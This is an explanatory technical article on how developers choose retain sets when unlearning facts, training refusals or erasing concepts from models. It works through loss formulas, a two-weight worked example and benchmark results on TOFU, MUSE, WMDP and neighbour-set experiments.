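# Choosing the Retain Set When Training a Model Not to Do Something

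## What is a retain set, and why is one needed?

Developers often want a trained AI model to stop helping with a kind of request, forget a fact, or stop drawing a certain person. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Developers usually do this by training the model a little further, which can damage behaviour that nobody wanted to change. They therefore train it at the same time on a retain set, a set of examples where the model should keep its existing or desired behaviour. The examples of what to remove form the forget set.

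For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained smaller language models on the resulting 4,000 pairs. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. The pairs about the chosen authors are the forget set, and the pairs about the remaining authors are the retain set. If the forget set includes Carmen Montenegro, an invented writer of historical fiction, the model should lose Montenegro's genre and everything else it learned about Montenegro. It should still know the invented authors in the retain set, the real novelists it learned about in earlier training, and facts unrelated to books. Ideally, the model would behave as if it had been trained on the retain set without the forget set.

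### Why training on the forget set alone spreads damage

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large collection of numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights to reduce a loss, a single number that is high when the model does badly on some set of examples. For ordinary text the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over the examples. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest, so training moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, many times over:

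new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The trouble is that the same weights serve everything the model does. Suppose that a developer takes one small step to reduce a forget loss, a number that falls as the model loses the unwanted fact. The loss on some other examples, ones worth keeping, then changes by roughly

− step size × ⟨forget gradient, retain gradient⟩

where the brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point broadly the same way and negative when they are opposed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, use this approximation to explain the conflict between removing and keeping. When the gradients are opposed, the step that removes Montenegro's genre also makes the model worse on the examples worth keeping. Close neighbours are the likely victims. All the invented authors come with questions and answers of the same form, so a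 change of weights that makes correct answers about one of them less probable will tend to do the same for the rest.

A forget loss alone does not stop training from damaging the model's other abilities. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that a model that answers "I don't know" to every question has, in a sense, forgotten its target very well. They also show that the simplest way to remove a fact, increasing the ordinary loss on it, has no natural stopping point. That loss is a negative log probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In a simple classifier they analyze, the gradient on an example stays the same size even after the model has forgotten it. The weights therefore keep changing after the forgetting is done, which harms whatever else depends on them.

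### One objective in four settings

The common remedy is a second term in the loss:

loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss is the part of the total loss computed on the retain set, and it rises when the model departs from the behaviour it should keep. The developer sets a number, λ (lambda), that determines how much these departures count. A typical training step draws a few examples from each set and moves the weights against the combined gradient. Where the two parts of the gradient conflict, the retain part cancels some of the movement. This can also protect the model's behaviour on prompts outside the retain set, because that behaviour depends on the same weights.

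When a model is trained to unlearn facts, the forget loss falls as the model loses its knowledge of the forget set. The retain loss can take several forms. One is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain answers, which trains the model to give the answers written in the data. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions of the model in training and those of a frozen copy of the original. This trains the model to predict whatever the original would have predicted, including its mistakes. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, instead use the squared distance between the internal activations that the new and original models produce on the same harmless text.

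Refusal training fits the same formula, although neither part of it pushes a loss upwards. The forget set consists of harmful requests with refusals as the desired responses, and the retain set of harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as

α × loss on harmful requests + (1 − α) × loss on harmless requests

with α between 0 and 1, so that (1 − α)/α plays the part of λ. At α = 0.2 the harmless term has four times the weight of the harmful one, and at α = 1 there is no retain loss at all. Some of the harmless requests may be contrastive examples, written to look like harmful ones.

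Harmlessness tuning replaces the model answer with a judgement: a preference between two responses, or a score, which researchers call a reward. A standard method for preferences is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt with a preferred response *w* and a rejected response *l*, its loss is

−(1/β) log σ( β log [p(w)/p₀(w)] − β log [p(l)/p₀(l)] )

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under a frozen reference copy, β a positive constant, and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability, relative to the reference copy, faster than the rejected one. On a harmful prompt the refusal is the preferred response. On a harmless prompt the helpful answer is, and pairs of that kind do the work of a retain set. With rewards, the developer can weight harmful and harmless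 prompts in the same way as in refusal training. Xue and colleagues do so with a reward that comes from a rule for checking whether a response is harmful.

Concept erasure is unlearning in image generators, where the target is a subject, a style or a kind of content. The generators here are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, predicting the noise at each step, guided by a text prompt. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (Bui, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) uses a forget loss that is the squared difference between the new model's prediction for the unwanted concept and the original model's prediction for a neutral phrase such as "a photo". The neutral phrase is an anchor, meaning the prompt, concept or internal state whose output the model learns to give in place of the removed one. The retain loss is the squared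 difference between the two models' predictions for a concept that should survive, again multiplied by λ.

### Methods and benchmarks

Methods of unlearning differ mostly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent, the crudest method, reverses ordinary training by raising the prediction loss on the forget set, and in its pure form it has no retain loss. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds an ordinary prediction loss on the retain set to gradient ascent. Maini and colleagues weight the two losses equally, which amounts to λ = 1.

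Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, keeps the aim of gradient ascent but tames it. They took the DPO loss and dropped the preferred response, so that each forget example counts only as a rejected one. What remains is

(2/β) × log( 1 + [p/p₀]^β )

averaged over the forget set, with p and p₀ now the probabilities of the answer that the model should forget. This quantity cannot fall below zero, and the push on an example fades as its probability drops well below the original value. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

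A developer can also use DPO with both responses, training the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. Maini and colleagues found that loss unstable. Their own variant uses ordinary training on a hundred wordings of "I do not know the answer", together with a retain loss.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) attributes it to Li and colleagues. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) sets it out, the loss at a chosen layer is

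‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + β × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

where h is the hidden state of the model in training, h₀ that of the original model, u a direction picked at random, and c a number that sets how far along it to push. The constant β here is simply λ under another name. On forget text the hidden state drifts towards something meaningless, while on retain text it stays close to where it was.

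Researchers judge these methods on a small number of shared tests:

- TOFU is the task with the invented authors. Besides the forget and retain sets it has questions about real authors and about world facts, which measure damage at growing distances from the target.
- WMDP, from Li and colleagues, consists of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A low score after unlearning is the goal, and guessing yields 25%.
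- MUSE, which Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built from news articles and the Harry Potter books, rates unlearning on six criteria, among them verbatim copying, remaining knowledge and general usefulness.
- MMLU, the test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and serves as a check on general knowledge.
- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 truly unsafe prompts for contrast.
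- OR-Bench, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, does the same on a larger scale, with 80,000 safe prompts that models may refuse, a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts. Its makers judged XSTest too easy for newer models.

### Why the retain set is a sample

Formally, the retain set is all the training data minus the forget set. Retraining from scratch on it would give the ideal unlearned model, but hardly anyone can use the full set in practice. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) assumes that a deployed model's true training corpus is inaccessible and substitutes a finite pool of examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, name storage and privacy as further obstacles. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), in *CURaTE*, observe that even when the whole corpus is available, it is too large to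 train on again. For image generators, Bui and colleagues call preserving every remaining concept "excessively expensive".

For refusals, the retain set can't be found by subtracting the harmful requests from all requests, because users keep writing new requests and there is no complete set to subtract from.

TOFU uses only a sample of its retain set in unlearning, even though every fact it taught the model is known. It requires that the work of unlearning grow only in proportion to the forget set, so its methods randomly draw at most one retain example for each forget example. Forgetting two authors takes five passes over 40 forget pairs, so at most 200 of the 3,960 retain pairs can be used in training.

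Someone has to choose what goes into a retain set. According to *SHRED* (2026), an unlearning method designed to work without one, the retain set is typically a held-out portion of the same domain as the forget set. Wang, Liu and colleagues combine general text from Wikipedia with a neighbour set of retain examples that resemble the forget set in topic, entities, wording or sentence form. For private information, *GRACE* (2026), a method for choosing both forget and retain sets, divides neighbours into direct ones, which concern the same entity, and indirect ones, which belong to the same domain. It also notes that a search for similar text can find examples relevant to a request but can't determine whether to forget or retain them.

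What belongs in the retain set depends on the purpose of the removal. In the book half of MUSE, the forget set is the text of the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan encyclopaedia about them. The model should lose the books but keep facts about their world, which is reasonable if the complaint is about copyright. If the aim were to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter, the encyclopaedia would belong in the forget set too.

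Researchers also disagree about how closely the retain set should resemble the forget set. Maini and colleagues expect that data close in meaning to the forget set would make a good retain set, because unlearning damages related knowledge. Li and colleagues gathered retain texts on biology and computing, but used general Wikipedia text instead so that the model would not relearn what it had just lost. The two approaches guard against different failures, so they conflict less than they appear to.

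### Two kinds of failure

Training a model not to do something can remove too much. In refusal training and harmlessness tuning, this leads to overrefusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. Cui and colleagues count a refusal as overrefusal when a safe and plausible answer was possible. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a model that won't say where to buy a can of coke, apparently because "coke" can also mean cocaine.

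In unlearning, the corresponding failure is over-forgetting, the loss of knowledge outside the forget set. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image generator that has unlearned Barack Obama and may also draw Will Smith less well. This loss can be hard to detect with a general test. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes models that have unlearned hazardous biology and can still say which pigment makes plants green, but produce gibberish when the same question follows a preface that mentions biosecurity. Ling and colleagues therefore measure the gap between a model's score on ordinary harmless questions and its score on the same questions accompanied by material from the removed domain.

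Unwanted knowledge or behaviour can also survive training or return afterwards, which is called leakage. For example, the model may still give the forgotten author's genre when the question is reworded, comply with a disguised harmful request, or draw the erased person in response to an unusual prompt. A retain set can contribute to leakage if it contains the unwanted facts in another form, because the retain loss then rewards the model for keeping them, and a larger λ strengthens that reward.

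Lee and colleagues use "privacy leakage" more narrowly, to mean any sign that lets an outsider work out that certain data was in the training set. Removal can cause leakage in this sense by going too far as well as by stopping short. If a model assigns a text a much lower probability than comparable texts it has never seen, an outsider can tell that someone made the model forget that text.

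## How can a small retain set protect what it does not contain?

A retain set of a few hundred examples can protect behaviour on other prompts only to the extent that this behaviour depends on the weights in the same way as behaviour on the retained examples. The overlap between the gradients for the two sets of prompts measures how similar this dependence is.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, apply the same inner-product approximation as *GRU* to any pair of examples. A step in unlearning has a forget part and a retain part, so its effect on the loss of some third example *q*, which is in neither set, is roughly

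− step size × ( ⟨forget gradient, gradient of *q*⟩ + λ × ⟨retain gradient, gradient of *q*⟩ )

The forget part raises the loss on *q* when its gradient opposes the gradient of *q*. The retain part can offset this rise only if its gradient overlaps with the gradient of *q*. If the overlap is zero, the retain set does not protect *q* in that step, however large λ is.

### An example with two weights

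In a linear model with only two weights, the output on an example is w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂, where w holds the weights and φ (phi) holds the example's features, two numbers that describe it. If training changes the weights by Δw, the output changes by Δw·φ. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is φ, so the overlap between two examples' gradients is the overlap between their features.

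Suppose the forget example is φf = (1, 0) and its output must change by −1. A near neighbour, φn = (0.8, 0.6), has an overlap of 0.8 with it, and a distant example, φd = (0, 1), has none. The table gives the smallest update that meets the conditions in each case.

| Retained examples | Δw | Change in forget output | Change in neighbour | Change in distant example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.8 | 0 |
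| Distant example | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Neighbour | (−1, 1.33) | −1 | 0 | +1.33 |
| Both | no update possible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the forget output by −1 requires Δw₁ = −1. Retaining the distant example requires Δw₂ = 0, but the second weight would not have changed without a retain set either, so the neighbour's output falls by the same amount in both cases. Retaining the neighbour instead requires −0.8 + 0.6 × Δw₂ = 0, so Δw₂ must be 1.33. The distant example's output, which would not have changed without a retain set, then changes by more than the forget output does. Keeping both retained outputs fixed requires Δw₁ and Δw₂ to be zero, so the forget output cannot change.

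Training usually penalises changes to retained outputs instead of forbidding them. Suppose the loss is the squared gap between the forget output's change and −1, plus λ times the sum of the squared changes in the two retained outputs. With λ = 1, the best update is (−0.68, 0.24), which lowers the forget output by 0.68, lowers the neighbour by 0.40 and raises the distant example by 0.24. With λ = 10, the forget output falls by only about 0.18. The penalty turns a strict conflict into a compromise, so the model forgets less than the developer wanted and still does slightly worse on both retained examples.

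Extra dimensions can remove the conflict. If every example has a third feature, equal to 0.5 for the forget example and 0 for the other two, the update (0, 0, −2) changes the forget output by −1 and leaves both retained outputs unchanged. This works because the third feature is nonzero for the forget example and zero for the retained ones. If it were also 0 for the forget example, the extra dimension would not help, and if it were 0.1, the third weight would have to change by −10 to have the same effect. The update (0, 0, −2) also changes the output for any other example whose third feature is nonzero. The output for an example with features (0, 0, 1) would change by −2, and checking the retain set would not reveal it.

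This is only an illustration, because a neural network's features change during training and the gradient formula holds only for small steps. But a large network resembles the case with extra dimensions, because a small retain set leaves most directions of change unconstrained. This makes forgetting possible but also leaves much of the model's behaviour unprotected.

The condition that makes an update impossible does apply to a working method. Wang, Liu and colleagues find the directions that the model's internal states occupy on retain examples, and restrict the update to directions those states barely occupy. They show that if the states on the forget examples lie wholly within the blocked directions, no permitted update can change them. They also varied the cut-off for "barely" while making a model forget two authors from TOFU. Blocking more directions made the model forget slightly less,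 with the word overlap between its answers about those authors and the true answers rising from 0.318 to 0.332 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blocking fewer directions brought almost no further forgetting, and reduced the overlap on retained answers from 0.923 to 0.908.

### Overlap in trained models

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives an exact formula for the damage in a linear model. It compares a model after gradient ascent on one deleted example with a model retrained without that example. The extra squared error on a retained example grows with the square of the overlap between its features and those of the deleted example. In the two-weight model, the squared overlap is 0.64 for the neighbour and 0 for the distant example.

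They also prove a limit on what retain data can do. In this second analysis, the model trains on random labels for the forget examples and correct labels for all the retain examples. With enough training, it agrees with the retrained model on every retained example. It can still be wrong on a new example that mixes features of retained and forgotten examples, and the error comes entirely from the forgotten part of the mixture. A retain set therefore protects its own members and new examples built from the same features, but new examples that closely resemble the forget set may remain unprotected even if the developer retains everything available.

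*PreUnlearn* (2026) measured damage to language models across 100 forget sets and found in every setting that damage decreased with distance from the forget set. The method changed the amount of damage but not this order. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) likewise found larger losses on retain examples whose internal states were closer to those of the forget set. Distance doesn't explain all of the damage, however. *PreUnlearn* also found that some subjects were more vulnerable than others, and that removing some subjects caused wider damage.

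Overlap can also be large without an obvious resemblance. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examined forget sets that include material the model never learned. It separated the effects of gradient ascent on learned and unseen examples, and found that the unseen ones caused most of the damage to the retain set. According to the paper, training on a learned fact has something specific to remove, but the gradient on unseen text has no such target and overlaps broadly with the gradients of ordinary text. Limiting the forget set to what the model knows may therefore protect retained behaviour as much as adding retain examples would.

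Chen and colleagues calculate how much overlap makes damage unavoidable. Suppose a developer limits the size of each step and demands a fraction *s* of the largest rise in prediction loss on the forget set that such a step could produce. Every step that meets the demand will also raise the prediction loss on the retain set if

cosine similarity of the two prediction-loss gradients > √(1 − *s*²)

Cosine similarity is the inner product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 when they point the same way. If the developer requires half of the possible forgetting, the limit is 0.87.

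The similarity is far higher in some models. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) measured similarities of 0.990 and 0.999 between forget and retain gradients in two kinds of image classifier. By Chen and colleagues' formula, a step could achieve only about 14% and 4% of the possible forgetting, respectively, before it harmed the retain set. In classifiers that had gone through grokking, where a model improves on new data long after it has fitted its training data, the gradients were closer to perpendicular and unlearning was more selective. How easily a retain set can keep unlearning selective thus depends partly on how the model came to store its knowledge, which a developer who receives a finished model can't choose.

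### What each retain loss holds fixed

The same retain examples can have different effects depending on the retain loss. Write p for the new model's probabilities for the next token, p₀ for the original model's, and h and h₀ for their hidden states. For a single token position, the usual choices are:

- Cross-entropy: −log p(correct token)
- KL divergence: Σ p(v) log[ p(v)/p₀(v) ], summed over every possible token v
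- Jensen–Shannon divergence: ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(p₀ ‖ m), where m is the average of p and p₀
- Hidden-state matching: ‖h − h₀‖²

Cross-entropy, the ordinary prediction loss, does not keep a model close to the original. It is lowest when the model gives the answer in the data a probability of 1, whatever probability the original model gave it. For example, if there are two possible answers and training raises the probability of the correct one from 0.6 to 0.9, cross-entropy falls from 0.51 to 0.11. Training on cross-entropy therefore encourages this change, whereas a KL penalty would discourage it, because the KL divergence from the original model rises from 0 to 0.23.

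When trained with cross-entropy on the retain set, the model may learn facts that the original model didn't know, along with the length and phrasing of the retain answers. It may then score well on the retain set after unlearning because it was trained on those questions, even if it has lost related knowledge that nobody tested. Sometimes the developer wants the extra learning, for instance when the original model's answers were poor.

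KL divergence holds the output probabilities fixed, including those of the wrong answers. Jensen–Shannon divergence does the same, but it is symmetric between the two models and can't exceed log 2, so a few badly damaged tokens can't dominate the loss. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) use it for both forgetting and retaining in *Unlearning That Lasts*. They stress that their model only reproduces the original model's output and doesn't learn the retain answers.

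Hidden-state matching compares the network's internal states instead of its outputs. If training leaves all later layers unchanged, keeping these states fixed at every token also keeps the output fixed. Matching hidden states is stricter than matching outputs, because different internal states can lead to the same prediction.

Losses that compare the new model with the original have a weakness at the start of training. The two models are then identical, so the retain loss and its gradient are both zero, and it can oppose damage only after some has occurred. Singh and colleagues show why this matters when the forget loss trains the model to answer "No idea". Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next token of that reply. The size of the forget gradient, measured at the model's raw output scores, is

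- with KL: 2(1 − q)
- with Jensen–Shannon: q(1 − q) log[(1 + q)/q]

At q = 0.01 these are 1.98 and about 0.05. With KL, the model therefore changes a lot before the retain loss has any effect. In the experiment with KL, the quality of the model's general answers dropped early and never recovered. With Jensen–Shannon, the forget and retain gradients grew together.

Singh and colleagues' Jensen–Shannon method achieved complete forgetting on questions about five little-known historical topics and kept 56.0% accuracy on retained questions, compared with 60.1% for the original model. The version with KL kept 51.3%, and gradient difference, which uses cross-entropy, kept 46.8%. These methods also differ in their forget losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the retain loss. The advantage also didn't carry over to hazardous knowledge. When Ling and colleagues set all methods to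 a similar degree of forgetting on that task, the Jensen–Shannon method's MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 24.0%, about the level of guessing, while RMU, which matches hidden states, scored 56.5%.

A cleaner comparison keeps the forget loss and changes only the retain loss. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give such results for the news half of MUSE:

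| Forget loss | Retain loss | Retained knowledge (higher is better) | Forgotten knowledge left (lower is better) | Verbatim copying left (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | KL | 23.1 | 27.1 | 14.1 |
| Gradient ascent | Cross-entropy | 34.2 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| NPO | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | KL | 33.3 | 36.6 | 16.6 |
| NPO | Cross-entropy | 38.6 | 46.1 | 0.3 |

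Without a retain loss, both methods destroyed the knowledge they should have kept. Cross-entropy preserved more of it than KL, but also left more of the unwanted knowledge, especially with NPO. However, *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which KL often gave better results. The evidence doesn't favour one retain loss for every task, and which one works better can depend on whether the developer cares more about facts or about copied text.

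The weight on the retain loss also matters, and a general test can miss its effect. Ling and colleagues, whose method moves the hidden states of forget text towards those of retain text, tried three weights on a retain loss that matches hidden states. MMLU accuracy was 56.6% at their usual weight of 260, 55.3% at 80, and 26.8% with no retain loss. When a question about hazardous knowledge came before each MMLU question, however, accuracy was 43.0% at the usual weight and 29.3% at 80. The weaker retain loss was enough to protect accuracy on ordinary questions, but not on the same questions in a context close to the forget set.

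### How many retain examples are enough?

If protection depends on which directions the retain set covers, more examples of the same kind should add little. Ling and colleagues tested this by shrinking a retain set of 500 Wikipedia passages. Each smaller set was part of the larger one, and they kept the total number of presentations the same, so the model saw each passage 20 times as often with 25 passages as with 500.

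| Retain passages | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.56% | 41.77% |
| 250 | 52.85% | 44.19% |
| 100 | 55.90% | 52.04% |
| 50 | 54.90% | 50.11% |
| 25 | 56.03% | 51.82% |

Cutting the retain set by 95% lowered the MMLU score by about half a point. The score was lowest at 250 passages, so it did not decline steadily, and the dip may be chance variation between runs. Accuracy on harmless questions that followed a hazardous one rose with the smaller sets. That rise is hard to interpret because the hazardous-knowledge scores for these runs are not reported, and a model that had forgotten less would also be less disturbed by the hazardous question. On another test, where a short harmful cue precedes a harmless question, accuracy fell from 56.25% with 500 passages to 48.44% with 25.

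*DUET* (2026), which trains a model to imitate a copy that has instructions to refuse, found similar results with 100, 200 and 500 examples in each of the forget and retain sets. So 100 of each were enough for that task, but because both sets grew together, the results don't show how few retain examples would have been enough if only the retain set shrank.

In an earlier study, *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) got much less encouraging results. They removed biology, physics, chemistry and economics in turn from a language model that had learned to answer school science questions. They started with about 5,000 retained questions from the same collection and reduced these in stages to one. Two of the existing methods began to lose accuracy on other questions from the collection at 1,000 retained questions, and all of them had lost a lot at 250.

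They also kept the number of examples constant and replaced some of the science questions with common-sense questions. When they had replaced 90%, accuracy on the retained science questions dropped sharply for every method. The set still contained about 500 science questions, but the 4,500 unrelated ones did not make up for the missing ones.

The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Most of MMLU's subjects are far from biological weapons or hacking, and answering its questions relies heavily on general abilities such as reading a sentence and comparing options. Even 25 Wikipedia passages exercise many of those abilities. Gao and colleagues tested questions that resembled the removed ones in form and subject. In the two-weight model, MMLU corresponds to the distant example and Gao and colleagues' questions correspond to the neighbour.

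The retain examples also differed in how much they could hold fixed. Ling and colleagues matched a hidden state of thousands of numbers at every token of a passage. In the other study, the answer to a multiple-choice question had the form "The answer is B", so an ordinary prediction loss on it constrains the model very little. Ling and colleagues also changed only selected weights, whereas the methods that failed with scarce data changed the entire model four times in a row. When more weights can change, the retain set has to prevent more kinds of unwanted change. Finally, Gao and colleagues describe no extra repetition to compensate for the smaller sets, so in their experiment having fewer examples may also have meant less training on the retain loss. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

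The amount of retain data needed also depends on the forget loss. Gao and colleagues repeated the test on TOFU with a tenth and then a hundredth of the retain data. A method that trains the model to give refusals kept 80.0% accuracy on retained authors with a tenth of the data, against 80.2% with all of it, and fell to 67.5% with a hundredth. A variant of gradient difference fell from 82.3% to 40.7% with only a tenth. Pushing a loss upwards disturbs more of the model than training it towards a fixed reply, so more retain data is needed to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

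Other experiments suggest that the retain set's coverage is the main constraint. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) replaced a varied retain set with questions from one substitute subject, either language or social science. Most existing methods then lost about 15 percentage points on the original retain subjects, although the paper's own method, which alters hidden states by projection, still performed well. Singh and colleagues tested their method on two tasks. It lost about 4 points of retained accuracy on historical topics, where the training and test questions for retention came from the same collection, and about 18 on a benchmark about famous people, where the retain examples used in training were completely different from those in the test. They attribute the lower retention on the second task to this mismatch.

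## Which neighbours of the removed material should be retained?

Unlearning does the most damage close to the forget set, so retain examples from that area should help most. But "close" can mean several things, and a developer with room for only a few hundred examples has to choose which meaning to use.

### Entity, domain and syntactic neighbours

Suppose that a model must forget the novelist J. K. Rowling, and that the forget set includes the question "When was J. K. Rowling born?" Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, compare three types of neighbour set:

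| Type | What it shares with the forget set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity neighbours | A close connection with the person | "What was Emma Watson's first lead role?" (Watson starred in the Harry Potter films) |
| Domain neighbours | A profession or field | "On which river did Mark Twain work as a steamboat pilot?" |
| Syntactic neighbours | The form of the question | "When was Nelson Mandela born?" |

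Nelson Mandela has no connection with Rowling, so the question about him is a neighbour only because of its wording. Earlier studies chose neighbours by subject. TOFU, for instance, uses other invented authors, who are domain neighbours. A question can also belong to two types. "When was Mark Twain born?" matches the forget set in both profession and form, so a fair comparison has to separate such questions from those that belong to only one type.

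### The argument for close neighbours

In *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) gave an early argument for retaining neighbours. They suspected that a general retain set would not teach a model to separate a person from related knowledge, and borrowed the idea of a "hard negative" from the training of text-matching systems. A hard negative is a wrong match that looks right. A system that must reject it has to learn a finer distinction than one that sees only obvious mismatches. By analogy, when a model is being trained to forget J. K. Rowling, a question about Emma Watson should teach it to separate Rowling from related knowledge, whereas a random encyclopaedia passage would not.

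Choi and colleagues picked 20 people with very popular Wikipedia pages as targets and chose ten neighbours for each by three rules. The two pages must link to each other, the neighbour's page must rank in the top ten by views over the past three years, and the neighbour must be a person. Some people were neighbours of several targets, so this gave 144 different neighbours. They used GPT-4o to turn all the pages into questions and answers, about 647 per person, which gave 15,651 forget examples and 90,954 retain examples. Because the retain set was so much larger, they sampled from it at random during training. They also added 50,000 general instructions as a second retain set.

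On Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights, NPO without retain data scored 89.7 out of 100 for forgetting and 0.0 for retention. With retain data, it scored 82.6 for forgetting and 46.6 for retention, compared with 51.2 for retention in the original model. This confirms that unlearning on such a scale needs retain data. The result does not show that neighbours are better than other retain data, because the comparison was with no retain data and the training also included general instructions.

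*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reports the more direct test, in which two methods based on gradient ascent were each trained once with a neighbour set and once with general Wikipedia text. Replacing the neighbour set with general text lowered the score on neighbours from 0.584 to 0.564 when the retain loss was cross-entropy, and from 0.616 to 0.603 when it was KL divergence. The forgetting scores differed by less than 0.01. The benefit of using neighbours was far smaller than one might expect from the hard-negative argument.

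### Testing the form of the question

To test whether form matters separately from subject, Chang and Lee needed a way to measure it. They had GPT-4o replace names, dates, organisations, titles and awards with a placeholder, so that "When was J. K. Rowling born?" became "When was X born?" They then computed

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer question

where the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one masked question into the other. A similarity of at least 0.75 counts as the same form, and 0.4 or less as a different form.

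For example, "Where was X born?" is two edits away from "When was X born?" and has 17 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/17, or 0.88. The two questions count as having the same form, though they ask for different facts. The masked question about Mark Twain's river has 47 characters. Turning it into "When was X born?", which has 16, takes at least 31 edits, so the similarity can't exceed 0.34. The measure depends more on spelling than on grammar. "What is X's date of birth?" asks for the same fact as "When was X born?", but their similarity is below 0.75.

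Chang and Lee grouped the forget questions into clusters of at least three with the same form. They filled each form with names from outside the other neighbour sets and kept only questions the model could answer before unlearning. All the entity and domain neighbours differed in form from the forget questions, so the three types of neighbour did not overlap in the main comparison.

In the main experiment, Llama 3 8B was trained to forget ten famous people, covered by 150 questions. The neighbour sets contained 182 entity, 150 domain and 212 syntactic questions. A second experiment used Llama 2 7B and two authors from TOFU, with 40 forget questions and only 34 questions in each of the domain and syntactic sets. It had no entity set because TOFU doesn't define entity neighbours.

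They first ran four methods without a retain loss: gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and ordinary training on "I don't know" replies. Since a method that forgets more usually does more damage, they tuned all four to a forgetting score between 0.65 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for neighbours averaged four measures, including word overlap with the true answer and the probability of that answer. The table shows the percentage of its original score that each neighbour set lost in the experiment with famous people.

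| Method | Entity neighbours | Domain neighbours | Syntactic neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| "I don't know" training | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Syntactic neighbours lost the most performance with every method, and the order stayed the same when the training settings varied. Entity and domain neighbours lost about equal amounts, except with DPO. Questions that shared both a form and a subject with the forget set lost even more than those that shared only a form.

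The TOFU results are less clear. Chang and Lee write that syntactic neighbours suffered most there too, but their detailed scores don't show this. Domain neighbours lost 42% of their score under gradient ascent and syntactic neighbours lost 35%. Under DPO the losses were 55% and 42%, and under NPO they were equal. TOFU may be a poor test of whether form matters, because its questions all concern authors and its neighbour sets are small. Still, the evidence that form matters most comes from only one of the two experiments.

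A further test kept the form of the questions the same and varied their subject. The forget set was about people, yet after gradient ascent, scores fell by 51% on questions about people and by 79% to 84% on questions about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. If subject were the main cause of damage, the questions about people should have lost the most. Chang and Lee conclude that form matters more than subject. But the model had also scored lower on the other subjects before gradient ascent (0.58 to 0.66, compared with 0.77 for people), and weakly held knowledge may be easier to damage. The result also seems to conflict with their finding that a shared subject makes the damage worse.

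### Is it the wording or the kind of fact?

Questions of the same form usually ask for the same kind of fact. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" is worded like the question about Rowling, and it also asks for a date of birth. If the model gets worse at answering such questions, it could have become worse at responding to the phrase or at recalling birth dates.

Chang and Lee had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question and tested the unlearned models on those. If the damage depended only on the wording, paraphrasing should have removed the difference between syntactic neighbours and questions of a different form, but the difference only shrank. After gradient ascent, the paraphrased syntactic neighbours lost 56% of their score and the others 49%. After training on "I don't know" replies, the losses were 78% and 76%. This suggests that the kind of fact accounts for at least part of the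 damage, which Chang and Lee allow for when they mention "underlying semantic relationships". Which of the two causes the damage matters little to a developer whose retain set consists of questions like the one about Mandela, which match in both sentence pattern and kind of fact, but it would matter if someone tried to protect the model with questions that copied only the sentence pattern.

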